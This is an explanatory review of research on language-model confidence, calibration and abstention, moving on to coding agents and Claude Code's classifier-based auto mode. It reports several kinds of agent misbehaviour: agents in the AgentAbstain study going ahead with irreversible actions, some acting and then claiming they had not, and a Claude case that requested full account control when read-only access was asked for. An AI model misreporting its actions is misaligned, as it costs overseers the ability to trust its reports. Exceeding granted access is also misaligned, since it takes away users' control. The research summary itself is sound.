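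The models people use have been through that later training, and their token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four sets of questions and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average calibration error was 0.31 in both cases, but the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Discrimination rose from 57% to 76%, so the ranking of the answers had changed too. The models' stated percentages for the same answers had a discrimination of 70%, between the two token scores.

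A threshold on token probabilities is therefore valid only for the prompt the developer tested it with. This is manageable in a finished product, where the prompt is fixed, but it makes published comparisons between the two kinds of score hard to rely on.

### A stated percentage

Asking the model for a percentage works even when its developer keeps the token probabilities private. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same 99 trivia questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. The results were good:

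| | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 92% | 91% |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 94% | 96% |
| Brier score | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| Brier score if it always stated its overall accuracy | 0.074 | 0.083 |

The last row, derived from the accuracies, shows that the stated percentages contained information about individual answers. But the two models made only eight and nine mistakes, so the discrimination figures are rough.

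Other models and tasks give much worse results. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), the older GPT-4o had calibration errors between 0.20 and 0.40 on three collections of claims. Users can't assume that confidence percentages that were reliable for trivia will be reliable for other tasks.

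The wording of the request also affects the reported confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, for example by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The rewording moved the confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. At Calvin's rate of 33 messages a day, the agent would handle one to three of them differently.

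Checking these scores also requires accurate marking. The automatic marking had rejected seven right answers, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". When a right answer with a confidence of 0.95 is marked wrong, it looks like overconfidence, and there were so few real mistakes that a handful of these marking errors would have changed the conclusion.

### Agreement among repeated answers

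A developer can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This resembles the MIT agent's use of the share of neighbours that have the predicted action. But each of those neighbours was a separate decision by Calvin, so five that agreed were good evidence about his habits. Repeated answers all come from the same model, so they can share the same misconception.

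Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three more answers from the same model. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three repeated the mistake. No threshold on agreement can catch those errors, because they have the highest possible agreement score. Agreement's discrimination between right and wrong answers was 77% for DeepSeek and 79% for Sonnet, well below that of the confidence percentages the models stated. Sonnet's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.148, twice what it would have been if the model had always stated its overall accuracy.

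Agreement was a better measure of confidence in the fact-checking study. Scoring GPT-4o's confidence by whether its judgements stayed consistent under different assumptions reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.30 on one collection of claims and from 0.40 to 0.27 on another. This method found more of the mistakes, perhaps because it varies the reasoning instead of only repeating the question.

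### A trained probe or verifier

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Training one requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of open models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after the models had read a question but before they wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other collections of factual questions, and did so better than the models' own stated predictions. A probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a program would pass its tests with a discrimination of 88%. The length of the request alone gave 66%, so the probe had detected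 more than that long tasks tend to be hard.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested calibration on four sets of factual questions and found that a probe of the models' activations was far better calibrated than the percentages the models stated. The researchers then trained the models to state the probe's score, so that users could benefit without access to the activations. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its scores no longer matched the accuracy, so a threshold set on the factual questions would not have suited them. Neither the probe nor the retrained models detected answers that were consistently wrong.

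Developers can train a model's stated confidence without a probe by having the model attempt each question many times and using its success rate as the target. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines this rate with whether the particular answer was right. But 61% of the resulting targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model often got a question right every time or never. Training on them directly would have taught it to state extreme values, so the researchers selected an equal number of examples for each target value.

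A verifier instead checks the finished answer, for example by running tests on a program or having another model look for mistakes. It can find an error that appears in every attempt, unless it makes the same error itself.

Nearly all these studies use questions with one checkable answer. A model's training gives it little evidence about where Calvin wants a message filed, and good calibration on trivia doesn't show that it can estimate his preferences. It would have to learn those from his past decisions, as the MIT agent did.

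### Questions that have no answer

A confidence score is useful only if a low score changes what the system does. Most conversations with a language model have no separate threshold, and the model itself determines whether it answers.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested this decision in 20 models. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, along with others that it should. The questions fall into six groups:

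- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The facts supplied are incomplete.
- The user's intention is unclear.

One example is a question about how much medicine to give a dog, which includes the prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. A model could pass by saying it didn't know, pointing out what was missing or asking for it.

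The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly all on one collection of unknowable questions to almost none on a medical dataset with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect large differences but not to rank models with similar scores.

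Training a model to reason at length before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average, even though it improved accuracy on problems that had answers. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were made from, so size and pretraining don't explain the drop. The reasoning often expressed doubt but still ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states indicate that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't reflect this.

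This suggests that part of the problem is the threshold, not the score. The model has some evidence that it should abstain, but training has led it to answer anyway. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions, which supports this explanation.

### Abstention in newer models

Newer models abstain more often in some tests, but a high abstention rate may only mean that a model is reluctant to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain, then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the original questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, the Gemini models on about 6%, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra on almost none.

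Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increase was Astra's, from 63.0% to 74.1%. Some abstention on the original questions was surely justified, because a model may be unable to identify the right answer even when it is present. But abstention rates depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer was present.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports how often models declined both answerable and unanswerable questions, with and without first searching a collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows why both figures are necessary:

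| Setting | Declined unanswerable questions | Did not attempt answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no extended reasoning | 45.0% | 30.1% |
| No search, extended reasoning | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| One search, no extended reasoning | 87.7% | 21.3% |
| One search, extended reasoning | 73.7% | 4.0% |

Without a search, neither version of the model separated answerable from unanswerable questions well. The version with reasoning appeared much worse at abstaining, but the version without it also declined many questions it should have attempted. With a search, the reasoning version declined most unanswerable questions and hardly any answerable ones. Reasoning harms abstention less when the model has documents that don't contain the answer. The newer Gemini 3 Flash also improved with a search, declining 71.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 3.7%, while still attempting 95% of the answerable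 ones.

Offering abstention as an explicit choice also helps. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents on data-analysis questions with and without the data. Without the data or an option to abstain, Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the expected answer 85% of the time, presumably from general knowledge or by elimination. When the researchers added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the model chose it 59% of the time without the data and never with the original data. This is much better discrimination than in the Arctic test, but the model still answered about two in five questions without the data.

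### Stating the target in the instructions

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how developers test their models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scored no higher than a wrong answer. A model with even a 1% chance of being right does better by guessing, so developers who want high scores will train models that guess.

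They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the target. The same threshold comes from Horvitz's formula with a gain of 1 and a loss of t/(1 − t). For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the scores are:

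| Target t | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a confidence target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 0.67, so the model would gain by ignoring the instruction to answer only above 0.75.

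Stating the confidence target puts something like the do-it threshold into the prompt, where each user can change it. If a test penalises mistakes without stating the penalty, a model that often abstains does best under a large penalty and one that rarely abstains does best under a small one. When the target is stated, a single model can adjust to each penalty, an ability Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. A tester can check for it by changing the target and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

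The penalty encourages abstention but doesn't give the model better information about when it is wrong. Suppose the model estimates a 90% chance that its answer is right when the real chance is 60%. With a target of 0.75, the expected score for answering is 0.6 based on the model's estimate, but the real average is −0.6.

Getting a model to follow different targets has also been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier attempts produced models that failed to distinguish between targets, and claims the first success in training a single model to do so. Its stated goal is an accuracy of at least p among the questions the model answers, which is weaker than requiring each answer to meet the target. Three answers with chances of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 of being correct average 0.82, so they satisfy a target of 0.8 even though one falls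 well short. If Calvin cares about every deletion, he needs each one to meet the target.

### Agents that predict their own success

An agent built on a language model can carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing a program and running it. Before handing over the task, a user would like to know how likely the agent is to succeed.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. For each of three models, a separate run of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. This run could read the code but could not execute the tests that would decide the outcome.

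| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates hardly distinguished solved tasks from failed ones. Seeing the finished work didn't improve the estimates. In one task, one model's estimate was 45% beforehand because a crucial setting would be hard to find. After the model read a plausible solution that failed, its estimate rose to 82%. The estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the later ones for every model, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

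Confidence estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude usually fell during a task, by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. An agent that stopped when its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned tasks it would have completed successfully, as well as ones it would have failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it only lowered the estimates across the board. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past results, reduced the error to 0.01. But discrimination stayed at 58%, so the recalibrated estimates would mostly be close to 35%. A user could learn from them not to trust the agent in general, but not which tasks to check. For Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs lowered estimates more on failed tasks, which would be a real improvement if a larger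 test confirms it.

Newer agents solve more of these tasks, and that alone would make them look less overconfident. If an agent always estimates a 75% chance of success and its success rate rises from 25% to 75%, it becomes perfectly calibrated without getting any better at judging which tasks it will solve. A test of newer models would therefore also need to report discrimination, which measures that ability.

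### Why many steps are harder than one

When Calvin's agent files a message, one prediction leads to one action, and he can see whether it was right. In a task with twenty steps, the confidence in each step is not so simply related to the result. If each step had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all twenty would be right only 36% of the time. For a 95% chance of getting all twenty right, each step would need about a 99.7% chance.

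Real errors aren't independent, so multiplying the confidences of an agent's steps can misstate its chance of success. An agent that runs its program may notice a mistake and repair it, so the true chance can be higher than the product. But if it misunderstands the request at the start, every later step looks sensible while serving the wrong goal, and the product is much too high.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how well such products predict success by replacing each step's confidence with a random number. On some sets of tasks, the products still separated failed attempts from successful ones, because failed attempts tended to be longer and multiplying more random numbers tends to give a smaller product. A developer could get much of the same benefit by counting steps. With real confidence scores, GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets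 of tasks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

Useful feedback is also scarcer for agents that do long tasks. Filing 33 messages in a day gives 33 results, each about a specific decision, while a long programming task gives only one, and if it fails, the user may not know which step was responsible. A mail agent can collect the 59 faultless results that establish a 5% error limit in days, but an agent doing a few long tasks a week would need months.

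### Knowing when to stop or ask

An agent may also find a reason to stop only after it has started. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with the first task in each pair. The second task is the same except for one change that gives the agent a reason not to act, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool. To pass the second task, the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification without first carrying out the critical action. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% right.

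Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Agents passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but 59.1% of those where they should stop. Of the reasons to stop, conflicting evidence was the hardest to recognise and a missing tool was the easiest. Language models generated the tasks, but three people checked a sample and judged 94% to 98% of it well designed.

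The failures differed in how much harm they could do. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took no critical action but didn't say why. In 19.7% it went ahead, and in another 2.6% it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking were contradictory. Asking at that point is too late, so the agent needs to check for anything that could stop it before taking a step it can't reverse.

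The agents also refused tasks that would change something about as often as tasks that only asked for information (63% and 62%). A user of the MIT agents could require more confidence before deletion than before filing, but these agents didn't make a similar distinction on their own.

Measuring uncertainty can reduce performance. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average task success fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, as agents received more elaborate instructions for assessing their uncertainty. This drop is worth accepting only if the agents' clarifying questions prevent serious mistakes.

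### Approval settings in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In the MIT scheme, this is a do-it threshold of 1 for every such action. Users could also turn off all the prompts, which is like setting the threshold to 0.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically allowed certain commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

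A high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Real users may be more careful, because the testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. But the lower stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, which suggests that frequent questions make each answer less valuable.

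In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace manual approval with a new "auto mode" as the default for individual and team subscribers. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

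This is good evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers better than a tired reviewer does. It is weaker evidence about the total burden on users, because the announcement omits the overall rate at which the classifier blocks harmless actions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of that gap. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

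Anthropic also studied how users' habits change with experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems.

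This resembles the gradual delegation that Kozierok and Maes recommended. But their user was meant to delegate after seeing how accurate the agent's past predictions were at each level of confidence. Claude Code's users rely on their own experience, which may include mistakes they never noticed. People who had bad experiences may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

### Confidence and permission

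The do-it threshold used a single number to cover both whether the agent was likely to be right and whether the user would let it act alone. Auto mode deals almost entirely with permission. The classifier doesn't estimate whether a change to a program will work, so it will let the agent make a useless edit to a local file. The user can discard the edit, and tests may show that it was wrong.

An agent can also be confident that an action will succeed but lack permission to take it. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full control of the account, and a classifier blocked the action. The role would very likely have provided the access, so a threshold on the chance of success would have allowed the action, even though the role granted far more than the person had asked for.

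Some permissions shouldn't depend on confidence. Auto mode has a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and organisations can add their own. Under the MIT scheme, Calvin could ban automatic forwarding altogether, but he couldn't forbid it for strangers while allowing it for colleagues.

Permission isn't a substitute for confidence either. Calvin may allow his agent to file any message, but it can still put half of them in the wrong folder. Auto mode doesn't show programmers anything like the confidence score that the MIT agent displayed next to each prediction, so it gives them little help deciding which finished work to check. A sensible agent would check for permission first, then use a confidence score to decide whether to take a permitted action or ask about it.

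In a recent interview with Rogers, *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes said that developers optimise agents from an engineering point of view but "not at all" for "human-design issues". She was also concerned that misplaced confidence leads users to trust answers from AI tools when they shouldn't. Better calibration would address only part of this problem, since a user who no longer reads the prompts won't notice a low confidence score. Meyer and colleagues warn that even a well-calibrated percentage can encourage too much trust, because a precise number looks authoritative.

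The table compares the MIT scheme with question-answering language models and with Claude Code's auto mode, where the "threshold" is the classifier's decision to allow or block an action.

| | MIT agents | Language models answering questions | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of confidence | Distances to the user's past decisions, and how many of them agree | Token probabilities, a stated percentage, repeated answers or a trained probe | A classifier's judgement of risk and permission, with no score for whether the work is right |
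| Who sets the threshold | The user, separately for each action | Usually the developer, through training, though a user can state a target | Anthropic, with extra rules from users and organisations |
| Evidence of calibration | None reported, but some discrimination with simulated users | Good for two recent models on trivia, poor in many other tests, and sensitive to the prompt | None reported, but the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands in one experiment |
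| What happens below the threshold | The agent makes a suggestion, or stays silent if confidence is also below the tell-me threshold | The model should abstain or ask, but often answers anyway | The agent tries another way or asks, and returns to manual approval after repeated blocks |
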